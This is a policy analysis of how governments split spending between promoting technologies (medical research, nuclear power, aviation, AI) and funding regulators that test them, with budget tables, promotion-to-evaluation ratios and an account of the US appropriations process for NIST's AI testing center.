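# How governments divide spending between promoting a technology and testing it

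## What counts as promotion and what counts as evaluation

Governments pay both to advance new technologies and to check whether they are safe. One public body funds research, builds laboratories or subsidizes early buyers. Another reviews designs, inspects factories and, where the law allows, decides whether a product may be sold. Spending on the two can differ by a factor of two or of several hundred, perhaps without anyone having chosen the ratio.

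In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves or refuses new medicines, belong to the same department. But Congress handles the FDA's money in its agriculture subcommittees and most of the department's other money elsewhere. The split reflects the FDA's beginnings in the Department of Agriculture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). A legislator can vote on both sums every year without having to compare them.

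*Promotion spending* is public money meant to advance a technology or spread its use, such as research grants, computing facilities, subsidies and demonstration projects. *Evaluation capacity* is the staff, money, equipment, access and legal powers with which a public body can examine a technology's safety and performance. The *promotion-to-evaluation ratio* is promotion spending divided by evaluation spending for the same technology and year, so it reflects only the money part of evaluation capacity. A government that spends twenty dollars on promotion for every dollar on evaluation has a ratio of 20:1.

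### Who promotes and who examines

For medicines, NIH pays for research in universities and in its own laboratories. The FDA evaluates the safety and effectiveness of new medical products before companies sell them and monitors the products afterwards, according to *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

The Department of Energy funds reactor research and demonstration plants, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors. The mission statement in the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) puts protecting public health and safety first. In aviation, the space agency NASA also researches civil aircraft, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots and runs the air traffic control system. The FAA's safety organization had 7,477 employees in January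 2026, according to its *2026 AVS Workforce Plan*.

Many federal bodies promote AI. The National Science Foundation pays for academic research, the Department of Energy builds supercomputers, and since November 2025 the White House has led the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science. Testing is mainly the job of one center, CAISSI, in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and renamed it CAISSI in 2026.

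NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Another task is guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is closer to promotion than to testing. *Regulators' Budget*, a data series from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, includes the FDA, the NRC and the FAA among federal regulators, but not NIST.

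Outside the United States, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does comparable testing. The European Commission's AI Office (EU AI Office) enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also promotes AI.

### Choices that move the ratio

An agency's total budget can be a poor guide to how much it spends on examination. The FAA received about $22.6 billion in regular funds for fiscal year (FY) 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), most of which went to air traffic control and airport grants. Its organization for safety oversight and certification received $1.8 billion, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. One part of that organization, the Aircraft Certification Service, received $379.2 million, according to the *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter* from the AIA, the manufacturers' trade association. All three are enacted sums for the same year,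 and the largest is about sixty times the smallest.

Fees matter most for medicines. Congress approved about $3.1 billion for the FDA's programs on human drugs and on biologics (vaccines, blood products and similar medicines) in FY2026. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, taxpayers supply $944 million of this. The other $2.2 billion or so comes from user fees, which companies pay to fund the public examination of their products. The taxpayer share measures what examination costs the public, but the $3.1 billion total is a better measure of how much examination the FDA can carry out.

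Multi-year pledges are the most common source of error in counting promotion spending. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from more than 15 agencies in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). A commitment differs from an appropriation, which is money a legislature allows an agency to spend for a stated purpose, but the two can overlap. Most of the Energy Department's funding for research teams under the mission comes from its regular annual appropriations, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Adding the pledge to the department's research budget would therefore count some dollars twice.

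Even a single budget line can be misleading. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had no money in FY2025 or FY2026. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the money would come from hydrogen funds Congress had already appropriated, so it does not appear in the department's headline total. Offices for cybersecurity, biofuels and buildings also have AI money. The department's advanced research agency had $117.5 million in FY2025, but the table of AI spending lists the agency's FY2026 amount as "TBD".

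Research on how to test a technology could count as either promotion or evaluation. The federal rules in NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by the government's science statisticians, require agencies to exclude routine product testing, quality control and routine monitoring from their research totals, but to include tests of experimental prototypes. A study of how to measure a new kind of hazard will normally count as research too, because it is novel, systematic and uncertain in its outcome. A research total taken as "promotion" will therefore contain some work that serves examiners. The same rules separate major equipment and facilities from the conduct of research, so a total that follows them can omit a supercomputer, which is plainly promotion.

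Federal auditors have found projects wrongly counted as risk research. For FY2006, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on materials at the scale of a billionth of a meter, reported spending $37.7 million of its $1.3 billion on research into environmental, health and safety risks. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 did not study the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these explored how to clean up pollution with it. GAO calculated that the 22 projects accounted for about a fifth of the reported money. Counting them as other research raises the ratio of other research to risk research from about 33:1 to about 42:1. When GAO (2012) reviewed projects from 2010, it still could not tell, for 18 percent of them, whether they were mainly about risk.

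Some large sums spent on testing never appear in an examiner's accounts. Drug companies pay for most of the clinical trials whose results the FDA reviews, and AI developers test their own models. Adding that money would shrink the ratios, but it would treat a company's study of its own product as a public examination. Tax relief for corporate research promotes technology, but it is hard to count because it doesn't pass through any agency's appropriation and governments seldom publish the amount for each technology.

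Military spending can make up most of an agency's budget. In FY2026 the Department of Energy had $34.1 billion for defense, which includes nuclear weapons, and $15.0 billion for all other purposes, according to its *Budget in Brief*. Counting the department's whole budget as promotion of nuclear power would therefore mean counting mostly defense work. The official definition of research and development has also changed. In 2016 the White House budget office told agencies to stop including "pre-production development", a category that includes late-stage work on military systems. The instruction took effect with the FY2018 budget, according to NCSES's *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified*. Reported research and development spending can therefore fall across that date even if no program shrank.

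### One set of accounts, two ratios

A hypothetical country shows how much these choices can change the ratio of promotion spending to evaluation spending. Its research ministry spends $750 million this year on a new technology, including $50 million on methods for testing it. The government has also pledged $1,250 million for a computing center, to be paid in equal yearly installments over five years. A safety agency reviews new products with $40 million of public money and $60 million in company fees. It spends another $40 million of public money inspecting products already in use.

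| Item | First count ($ million) | Second count ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 700, promotion | 700, promotion |
| Research on test methods | 50, promotion | 50, evaluation |
| Computing center | 1,250, promotion | 250, promotion |
| Product review, public money | 40, evaluation | 40, evaluation |
| Product review, fees | left out | 60, evaluation |
| Inspection in use | left out | 40, evaluation |
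| Promotion total | 2,000 | 950 |
| Evaluation total | 40 | 190 |
| Ratio | 50:1 | 5:1 |

Both counts are defensible. A critic who compares what taxpayers have committed to the technology with what they pay to have its products approved gets 50:1. An official who compares a single year's promotion and evaluation, whoever pays for them, gets 5:1. Counting only one year of the pledge lowers the critic's ratio to 25:1. Including fees then lowers it to 10:1, including inspection to about 7:1, and moving research on test methods from promotion to evaluation to 5:1. The pledge and the fees account for most of the difference in these accounts. Newspaper comparisons are also most likely to treat these two items inconsistently, since a pledge makes a good headline and a fee does not look like government spending.

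### The count for the comparisons that follow

Promotion spending here means one fiscal year of public money from the bodies that fund the technology. It excludes military spending, tax relief, and multi-year pledges whose yearly share is unknown.

Evaluation spending means one year's funding, including fees, for the part of an agency that reviews products and inspects them in use. Where fees are large, the taxpayers' share appears beside the total. Research on test methods counts as evaluation if that part of the agency pays for it from its own budget. Otherwise, it is counted with the other spending of whichever body funds it. Tests that developers pay for count as neither promotion nor evaluation. Each figure is labeled as requested, proposed by a committee, enacted or spent.

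The evaluation figure for medicines is the $3.1 billion for the FDA's drug and biologics programs, excluding their shares of rent and headquarters costs. For aircraft, it is the $1.8 billion for the FAA's safety organization. The FAA's separate research account, $290 million in FY2026, mixes safety studies with work to bring drones into ordinary airspace, so it counts as neither promotion nor evaluation. All NRC and CAISSI spending counts as evaluation, which slightly overstates the figure for CAISSI because it also works against foreign regulation.

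Most of this has precedent. Febrizio and Warren (2020), in *Regulators' Budget*, continued a series on the cost of federal regulators that the economist Murray Weidenbaum began in 1977. They include fee-funded spending, leave out agencies whose main work is subsidy or procurement, and put the FAA at about $1.7 billion for FY2020, far below its full budget. The newest edition covers 77 departments and agencies (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Highlights of the Regulators' Budget Report 1960-2024*, 2026). However, the series counts the whole FDA, including food and tobacco, which suits a study of regulation in general better than a comparison with medical research.

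### Why the ratio does not measure adequacy

A high ratio of promotion to evaluation spending does not prove that evaluation is inadequate, because the two fund different things and their costs have no fixed relation. Building a second particle accelerator, for example, raises the ratio but creates no product to inspect. What examiners need depends on how many products arrive, how complex and dangerous they are, how much reliable testing the developers have done, and whether the law lets examiners see the evidence. The number of examiners needed for the most capable AI models has to be calculated separately.

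More funding also does not reliably lead to more examination. Between FY2008 and FY2024, the FDA's funding rose from $3.2 billion to $6.9 billion in 2024 dollars, and its staff doubled from 9,818 to 19,744 full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full working year. Yet GAO reported in 2024 that the agency could conduct fewer drug manufacturing inspections because it had lost investigators, who cited reasons including low pay and constant travel. Some of the growth went to new duties, such as regulating tobacco, rather than to older tasks.

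The ratio also combines kinds of work that protect the public in different ways. Examination before release can keep a dangerous product off the market if the examiner has the power to refuse it. Inspection of products in use catches faults that appear only with wear, large-scale use or carelessness, usually after some people have encountered them. Research on test methods protects nobody directly, but without it the other work may measure the wrong thing. Money for one of these purposes may also be unavailable for another. For example, the FDA is allowed to spend prescription drug fees on monitoring medicines already on sale, but GAO notes that the law on medical device fees does not explicitly allow general safety monitoring after sale.

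CAISSI and its predecessors have done all of this work within one center. The center has tested models with UK AISI before deployment. It has also assessed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. According to NIST, it has published research on the statistics of AI evaluations as well. A dollar spent on any of these counts the same in the ratio, although by the time an examiner finds a fault in an open-weight model, copies may be running on computers that no agency can reach.

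## How a government settles the budget of a testing body

Nobody in the US government is responsible for setting the ratio between promotion and evaluation spending. Each agency's budget is set through a separate series of decisions, which can take about two years, and the ratio is the result of those decisions. The budget of CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026, is an example of how this process works.

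### From an agency's proposal to its spending plan

NIST drafts a budget request and sends it to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the department's priorities. The department sends the revised request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which adjusts it to fit the President's priorities. OMB then combines every agency's request into the budget that the President sends to Congress.

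An agency works on several years' budgets at once. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in June 2026 NIST was spending its FY2026 money, waiting for Congress to settle FY2027 and preparing its request for FY2028. Officials who wanted more AI testing in FY2028 had to make their case more than a year before that year began, without knowing how much money they would have in FY2027.

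The President's request is only a proposal. In each chamber of Congress, an appropriations committee divides the total it may spend among 12 subcommittees. Each subcommittee's share, called its allocation, limits the spending in one bill. The subcommittee drafts the bill, and the full committee amends it and votes on it in a session called a markup. Negotiators from the House and Senate then agree on a final version, both chambers vote on it, and the President signs it.

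On January 5, 2026, the negotiators published their agreement on the FY2026 bill that covers NIST. According to fedbudgetguy's record, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, the House passed the bill on January 8, the Senate passed it on January 15, and the President signed it on January 23, almost four months into the fiscal year.

After the FY2026 law was signed, agencies had 45 days to send Congress a spending plan, which put the deadline in early March, more than five months into the fiscal year. According to the Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, these plans set the baseline for judging any later transfer of money between programs. NIST's timeline also includes time for the executive branch to review the plan. An enacted sum is therefore not a record of spending, though it is a better guide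 than a request to what an agency can spend.

### Which agencies share a bill

Subcommittee boundaries decide which agencies compete for money. The House and Senate draw them in mostly the same way.

| Technology | Promoter and its bill | Examiner and its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | NIH: Labor, Health and Education | FDA: Agriculture |
| Aviation | NASA aeronautics: Commerce, Justice and Science | FAA: Transportation and Housing |
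| Nuclear power | Department of Energy: Energy and Water | NRC: Energy and Water |
| AI | National Science Foundation: Commerce, Justice and Science; Department of Energy: Energy and Water | CAISSI, through NIST: Commerce, Justice and Science |

Agencies funded by the same bill compete directly, because a subcommittee that has reached its ceiling can give more to one only by taking it from another. Agencies funded by different bills compete only when the full committee sets the allocations, and at that stage it sets a total for each bill. The FDA therefore competes most directly with farm and rural programs, NIH with schools and job training, and the FAA with housing aid.

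In spring 2026, for example, House appropriators proposed cutting NASA's aeronautics research by $85 million, to $850 million, according to *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*. A legislator who wanted to give the $85 million to the FAA's aircraft certifiers could not have done so within the bill that funds NASA. The committee would have had to lower one subcommittee's allocation and raise another's.

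This arrangement protects the FDA's budget, because NIH's supporters cannot easily take money from it to pay for research grants. But it also lets Congress raise research spending sharply without changing the bill that funds the FDA, even if the research will eventually give the agency more products to examine.

Officials can compare the sums for promotion and testing before the budget request reaches Congress. The health secretary sees the requests of both NIH and the FDA, and OMB sees those of every agency. A president could choose a ratio between the two sums at that point. Congress would then split the request among its subcommittees and decide on each part separately.

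Nuclear power is the exception, since a single subcommittee funds both reactor research and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The two compete only weakly for money, because fees on the industry repay most of the NRC's budget and cutting it would free little for research.

AI falls between these cases. The testing center is funded in the same bill as the National Science Foundation, but a separate bill funds the Department of Energy, including its supercomputers and much of the Genesis Mission. The center's bill also pays for the FBI, federal prisons, the census and weather satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The $17 million increase that the administration wanted for the center in FY2027 is about 0.02 percent of that bill. Appropriators could grant an increase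 that small without noticeably cutting anything else, but they could just as easily overlook it.

Congress often packages several spending bills into one law without deciding their budgets jointly. The FY2026 act that funded NIST also contained the Energy and Water bill, so legislators voted once on the money for AI testing and for the Department of Energy's research. But subcommittees had written their parts under separate spending ceilings, and legislators could only accept or reject the whole package.

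### CAISI's money in FY2026 and FY2027

In the explanatory statement that accompanied the FY2026 law, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Of this, "up to" $10 million was to expand the work through CAISI. Congress set no minimum for the expansion, so NIST could have spent less than $10 million on it and still followed the instruction, provided that it spent the rest of the $55 million on other AI work.

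Gates and Szakal write that the administration asked to increase the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for FY2027. The center would lead US testing of commercial AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats. It would also promote the technology, working to "accelerate AI innovation, global adoption of American AI" and American dominance in the market.

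The center competed with other laboratories for this money. AI was the only program for which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested an increase beyond inflation. The same document proposed cuts of $52.9 million to basic measurement science, $29.5 million to quantum research and $20.4 million to biotechnology. At this stage, officials were therefore weighing AI testing against the measurement of physical quantities, not against AI promotion elsewhere in the government.

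| Stage | The center | NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026, enacted | up to $10 million | $1.85 billion |
| FY2026, starting point of the request | $11.0 million | $1.85 billion |
| FY2027, requested | about $27 million or $28 million | $854 million |
| FY2027, proposed by House committee | no separate figure in the summary | $1.3 billion |
| FY2027, proposed in Senate committee draft | no separate figure in the summary | $1.1 billion |
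| FY2027, stopgap until December 11, 2026 | existing level | existing level |

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than 20 other organizations urged House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the center. Their letter did not specify an amount.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13, 2026 by 32 votes to 28. According to the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the bill provides $1.3 billion for NIST and supports AI among other technologies. Gates and Szakal put the NIST laboratories' share at $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration requested and 14 percent below FY2026. To fund the center's increase from that amount, the House would have to cut the other laboratories about as deeply as the administration proposed.

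The Senate committee's draft is dated November 12, 2026, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST.

Congress usually separates authorization, which establishes a program and may suggest a yearly amount, from appropriation, which provides the money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

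None of these proposals has changed the center's funding. Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that on September 1, 2026 the House cleared a stopgap law, or *continuing resolution*, lasting until December 11. Such a law keeps agencies at existing funding levels unless Congress includes an exception. At the end of November Congress had not finished its full-year bills, and another stopgap was the most likely outcome, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House had reportedly suggested that the next stopgap end on March 31, 2027, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress chose the White House's date and made no exception for the center, half of FY2027 would pass before the requested increase could begin.

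### Why the published totals differ

Sources give the center's FY2026 budget as "up to $10 million", $10 million and $11 million. The first figure is Congress's ceiling, which the letter to House appropriators describes as a sum "allocated" to the center. The $11.0 million is the base NIST used for its FY2027 request. It need not contradict the ceiling, because Congress capped only an expansion of AI work through the center, not the center's whole budget. NIST's AI program as a whole is also $1 million above the figure in Congress's instruction, at $56 million against $55 million.

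The request appears as both $27 million and $28 million, most likely because of an inflation adjustment. NIST started from $56.0 million for all its AI work and added $0.947 million for inflation and $16.053 million for new activity, reaching $73.0 million. Adding only the new activity to the center's $11.0 million gives about $27 million. Adding the full $17.0 million increase gives $28.0 million, the figure Gates and Szakal use, which includes the inflation adjustment for NIST's entire AI program.

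Some accounts of the center's funding include a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Through this fund, the General Services Administration (GSA) advances money to agencies for computing projects and normally expects some or all of it back. NIST recorded a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2025, but the entry names no project, so it doesn't show how much the center received. The transfer increased the amount NIST was authorized to commit but was not part of its appropriation. Adding such a loan to the center's appropriation counts borrowed money as income. If the agency repays the loan from a later appropriation, a multi-year total will count the same dollars twice.

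The enacted budget of NIST, the agency that tests AI, rose from $1,157 million in FY2025 to $1,847 million in FY2026, an increase of 60 percent, while funding for its laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Most of the increase was $663.2 million for projects that individual members of Congress had requested. Many of those projects were at outside institutions, so the total budget overstates how much the agency itself grew.

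### Multi-year plans in Britain and limits on posts in the EU

The British government plans its spending several years at a time. In a spending review, the Treasury agrees on a budget with each department, which then divides its share among the bodies it funds. Parliament still votes on the money every year but seldom changes the plan.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds UK AISI from its research budget. Its October 2025 plan allocates UK AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The money is meant "to maintain current operations", according to a note in the plan. These amounts could change, because the department reserves the right to move money between years and programs.

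The plan sets out UK AISI's income until 2030, so the institute can offer longer contracts and commit to equipment without the American uncertainty about whether a new budget will arrive in October or March. The plan also meant that officials settled in 2025 how much Britain expected to spend on testing AI models that nobody had yet built. The £60 million is 9 percent less than the first year's sum and stays flat in cash terms, so rising prices will reduce what it buys.

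Britain also offers a way to check whether separate bills cause high ratios. The department listed UK AISI in the same table as UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. The research funder's planned budget rises from £8.8 billion in 2025/26 to almost £10 billion in 2029/30, though much of that money has nothing to do with AI. Still, officials had both budgets in front of them when they planned growth for the research funder and a flat budget for the testing body. Listing the two together therefore does not ensure that the testing body's budget grows.

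The EU restricts staff as well as money. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt a yearly budget that includes an "establishment plan", which limits the number of permanent and temporary posts in each institution. Officials of the EU AI Office count toward the European Commission's limit, so to add one, the Commission must obtain a new post or take one from other work. It can hire contract staff outside the plan, but usually for limited terms. An extra million euros for AI enforcement therefore may not add any permanent examiners. The American bill to put CAISI into law similarly capped the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove that cap.

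### Small steps and sudden jumps

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), Aaron Wildavsky argued that officials cannot reassess every program from scratch each year, because there are too many and people disagree about their value. Instead, they accept last year's amount as a base and debate a small change to it, a practice called *incremental budgeting*.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, expressed the idea in equations and fitted them to the budgets of 56 civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963. In the simplest version, an agency's behavior and Congress's each come down to a multiplication:

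- Request = *a* × last year's appropriation, plus a random amount
- Appropriation = *b* × this year's request, plus a random amount

An agency that usually asks for 10 percent more than its previous year's budget has an *a* of 1.10. If Congress usually grants 95 percent of the request, *b* is 0.95, and the budget grows by about 4.5 percent a year. Neither equation includes any other agency's budget, so the ratio between two agencies' budgets can change a lot without anyone deciding to change it. If a promoter's budget grows by 6 percent a year and an examiner's by 3 percent, the ratio between them doubles in about 24 years.

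Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so most policies stay in the hands of specialists and barely change. When a subject draws wide attention, new people and committees take it up, and policy can shift abruptly. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), they and their colleagues examined yearly changes in public budgets in several countries. They found more tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones.

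The request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million does not look incremental. It implies an *a* of about 2.5, an increase of 155 percent in one year. Congress's actions so far look very incremental, since the stopgap law leaves the center's budget unchanged. Both accounts allow for a year of little change, so the delay does not favor either. If Congress enacted the full request, that would be hard to reconcile with Wildavsky's account. It would fit Baumgartner and Jones's easily, although their theory would not have predicted the year or the amount.

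The answer also depends on which budget one examines. The $17 million would more than double the center's budget, but it is only 2 percent of what NIST's laboratories received in FY2026. A small program's budget can easily change by a large percentage, especially if the program is new.

Wildavsky's account is also hard to apply to a body this young, because he assumes that the participants agree on a base. In 2026 NIST started from $11 million, the science committee approved $20 million a year, and the sponsor of the committee's bill briefly proposed $100 million. A stopgap law sets a base by default, because it carries forward whatever Congress last agreed to.

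## Spending ratios in medicines, nuclear power and aviation

For FY2026, Congress provided about $16 for medical research for every dollar the FDA could spend on examining drugs and biologics. It provided $1.84 for promotion per dollar of evaluation in nuclear power, and 52 cents in aviation. The gap between medicines and the other two sectors remains under most counting methods, but the order of nuclear power and aviation depends more on which spending is included.

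| | Medicines | Nuclear power | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | NIH | Office of Nuclear Energy | NASA aeronautics |
| Promotion, FY2026 enacted | about $48,700 million | $1,785 million | $935 million |
| Examiner | FDA drugs and biologics programs | NRC | FAA safety organization |
| Evaluation, FY2026 enacted | $3,099 million | $971 million | $1,800 million |
| Ratio | 15.7:1 | 1.8:1 | 0.5:1 |
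| Evaluation, FY2027 requested | $3,111 million | $892 million | $1,836 million |
| Examiner's staff, FY2026 | 8,478 FTEs | 2,802 FTEs | 7,482 FTEs |
| Share of evaluation paid by fees | 70% | 84% | under 1% |

The FDA's funding figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, and its staff figure comes from the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. The nuclear figures come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. For aviation, NASA's budget figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the FAA's comes from the FAA. The staff totals include managers, lawyers and support workers, so they overstate the number of people who do the examining.

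The three fields differ more when promotion money is divided by the number of staff at the agency that does the testing. NIH has about $5.7 million for each full-time worker in the FDA's two programs. The Office of Nuclear Energy has about $640,000 for each NRC worker, and NASA aeronautics has about $125,000 for each worker in the FAA's safety organization.

Each ratio also changes a lot under a narrower definition of evaluation. All figures below are enacted FY2026 amounts in millions of dollars.

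| Count | Arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NIH against the whole FDA | 48,700 ÷ 7,069 | 6.9:1 |
| NIH against FDA drugs and biologics | 48,700 ÷ 3,099 | 15.7:1 |
| NIH against FDA human drugs alone | 48,700 ÷ 2,498 | 19.5:1 |
| NIH against taxpayers' share of drugs and biologics | 48,700 ÷ 944 | 51.6:1 |
| Office of Nuclear Energy against the whole NRC | 1,785 ÷ 971 | 1.8:1 |
| Office of Nuclear Energy against NRC reactor safety | 1,785 ÷ 502 | 3.6:1 |
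| Office of Nuclear Energy against taxpayers' share of the NRC | 1,785 ÷ 153 | 11.7:1 |
| Office of Nuclear Energy against NRC new reactors alone | 1,785 ÷ 91 | 19.7:1 |
| NASA aeronautics against FAA safety organization | 935 ÷ 1,800 | 0.5:1 |
| NASA aeronautics and FAA research against FAA safety organization | 1,225 ÷ 1,800 | 0.7:1 |
| NASA aeronautics against Aircraft Certification Service | 935 ÷ 379 | 2.5:1 |
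| NASA aeronautics and FAA research against Aircraft Certification Service | 1,225 ÷ 379 | 3.2:1 |

### Medicines

Counting the whole FDA budget overstates spending on evaluation, because 56 percent of it goes to other things, including food, tobacco, medical devices, animal medicines and rent. Counting only the human drugs program understates it, because that leaves out the reviewers of vaccines and blood products while keeping NIH's vaccine research in the total for promotion. NIH also funds work that leads to medical devices. Adding the FDA's $914 million device program to its drugs and biologics programs gives a ratio of promotion to evaluation of about 12:1.

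The more serious doubt is about how much of NIH's budget counts as promotion. Much of it pays for basic biology, research on behavior and studies of how to prevent disease, and a study of how cells divide may lead to a drug decades later or never. There is no official division between the money that promotes medicines and the rest. If half of NIH's budget counted, the ratio would be about 8:1. The ratio for medicines would fall below the 1.8:1 for nuclear power only if less than 12 percent counted, so the conclusion that spending on medicines leans most heavily toward promotion does not depend on the exact share.

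Since companies pay for most clinical trials, FDA reviewers mostly read the results. According to the FDA, the human drugs program divides its FY2026 money as follows:

| Part of the program | Money | Staff | Share paid by fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Drug Evaluation and Research | $2,231 million | 5,813 FTEs | 78% |
| Field inspection and investigation | $235 million | 1,063 FTEs | 32% |
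| Field laboratories | $32 million | 53 FTEs | none |

The center reviews applications and follows the safety of drugs already on sale. Field staff visit factories and trial sites. Testing by the FDA's own field laboratories takes little more than 1 percent of the program's money. Medicines therefore have a high ratio partly because the public pays for a great deal of research, while its spending on evaluation goes mainly to checking evidence that others have produced, which costs far less than running trials.

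Company fees pay for most of the review of applications, while taxpayers pay for about two thirds of the inspections, a difference that a single figure for the program doesn't show. A cut in taxpayer funding would therefore affect inspections more than reviews, unless the agency moved money between them.

The administration has asked for such a cut in its FY2027 request, which would lower taxpayer funding for drugs and biologics by 11 percent, from $944 million to $839 million. The administration expects fees to rise from $2,155 million to $2,272 million, which would leave the total almost unchanged and raise the fee share from 70 to 73 percent. A ratio based on total evaluation spending would therefore barely change, but one based on public money alone would rise by an eighth if NIH's budget stayed the same.

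### Nuclear power

The Office of Nuclear Energy supports existing reactors, helps companies develop new ones and pays for work on reactor fuel. Its FY2026 budget is less than twice the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, so spending on promotion and evaluation is much more evenly split than in medicines.

Unlike the FDA's drug reviewers, most of the NRC's technical staff work on products that have been in use for decades. The NRC reports these FY2026 amounts:

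| NRC program | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $412 million | 1,380 FTEs |
| New reactors | $91 million | 317 FTEs |
| Nuclear materials and waste | $141 million | 463 FTEs |
| Corporate support | $309 million | 574 FTEs |
| Inspector general | $19 million | 68 FTEs |

The regulator's work on operating reactors includes inspecting plants, reviewing changes to them and deciding whether to extend their licenses. It costs about four and a half times as much as work on new reactors. A country with no operating reactors could have the same program of new designs and a much smaller regulator.

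The ratio of nuclear promotion to the NRC's new reactors program alone is 19.7:1, about the same as NIH against the FDA's human drugs program. This overstates the imbalance, because the new reactors line excludes the buildings, computers and administration in corporate support. Sharing those costs among the technical programs by number of staff would bring the ratio down to about 13:1. The ratio also counts money the Office of Nuclear Energy spends on existing plants and their fuel. Even so, most of the apparent balance in nuclear power comes from supervising old reactors rather than examining new ones.

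The main count leaves out the $806 million that the Energy Department's Office of Science had for fusion in FY2026, because fusion does not yet supply commercial power. Including it would raise the ratio to 2.7:1. The NRC also does a little promotion. It planned to put $12.4 million of unspent money from earlier years into a program that supports nuclear education and research at universities. The evaluation total of $971 million excludes that sum.

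#### Loans and demonstration plants

The largest funding for nuclear power is often outside the Office of Nuclear Energy's budget. The 2021 infrastructure law provided about $2.5 billion for demonstrations of advanced reactors, in yearly installments that ended with about $600 million in FY2025. Adding that last installment to the office's FY2025 budget of $1,685 million raises the year's ratio from 1.8:1 to 2.4:1.

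Loans are harder to count, because a loan and a research grant of the same size are not equal amounts of promotion. The Energy Department's loan office had $35 million in FY2026, according to the House Science Committee, but that is the office's own budget, not the amount it can lend. In 2024 the department agreed to guarantee a loan of up to $1.52 billion, more than the NRC's annual budget, for restarting the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan. Adding a loan of that size to FY2026 promotion at face value would raise the ratio to 3.4:1, but the expected cost to taxpayers is much smaller because the borrower is supposed to repay it.

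For FY2027 the administration asked for a new $3.5 billion account for "baseload power", meaning plants that can run around the clock. It would include $300 million to raise the output of existing nuclear plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*. Like the proposed AI office, the account would draw on unspent hydrogen money.

#### The FY2027 proposals

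The administration requested $1,534 million for the Office of Nuclear Energy, down 14 percent, and $892 million for the NRC, down 8 percent. These requests would give a nuclear spending ratio of 1.7:1, or 2.1:1 including the $300 million for existing plants. House appropriators instead proposed about $1.8 billion for the Office of Nuclear Energy, slightly more than in FY2026.

The NRC would lose 196 full-time-equivalent staff, 104 of them from work on operating reactors. It attributes the reductions partly to faster license renewals and to efficiencies from a 2024 law on advanced reactors. Its funding to develop rules and methods for advanced designs would fall from $19.4 million to $14.7 million. The efficiency gains are forecasts, and the spending ratio would be the same if the NRC examined less instead of achieving them.

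### Aviation

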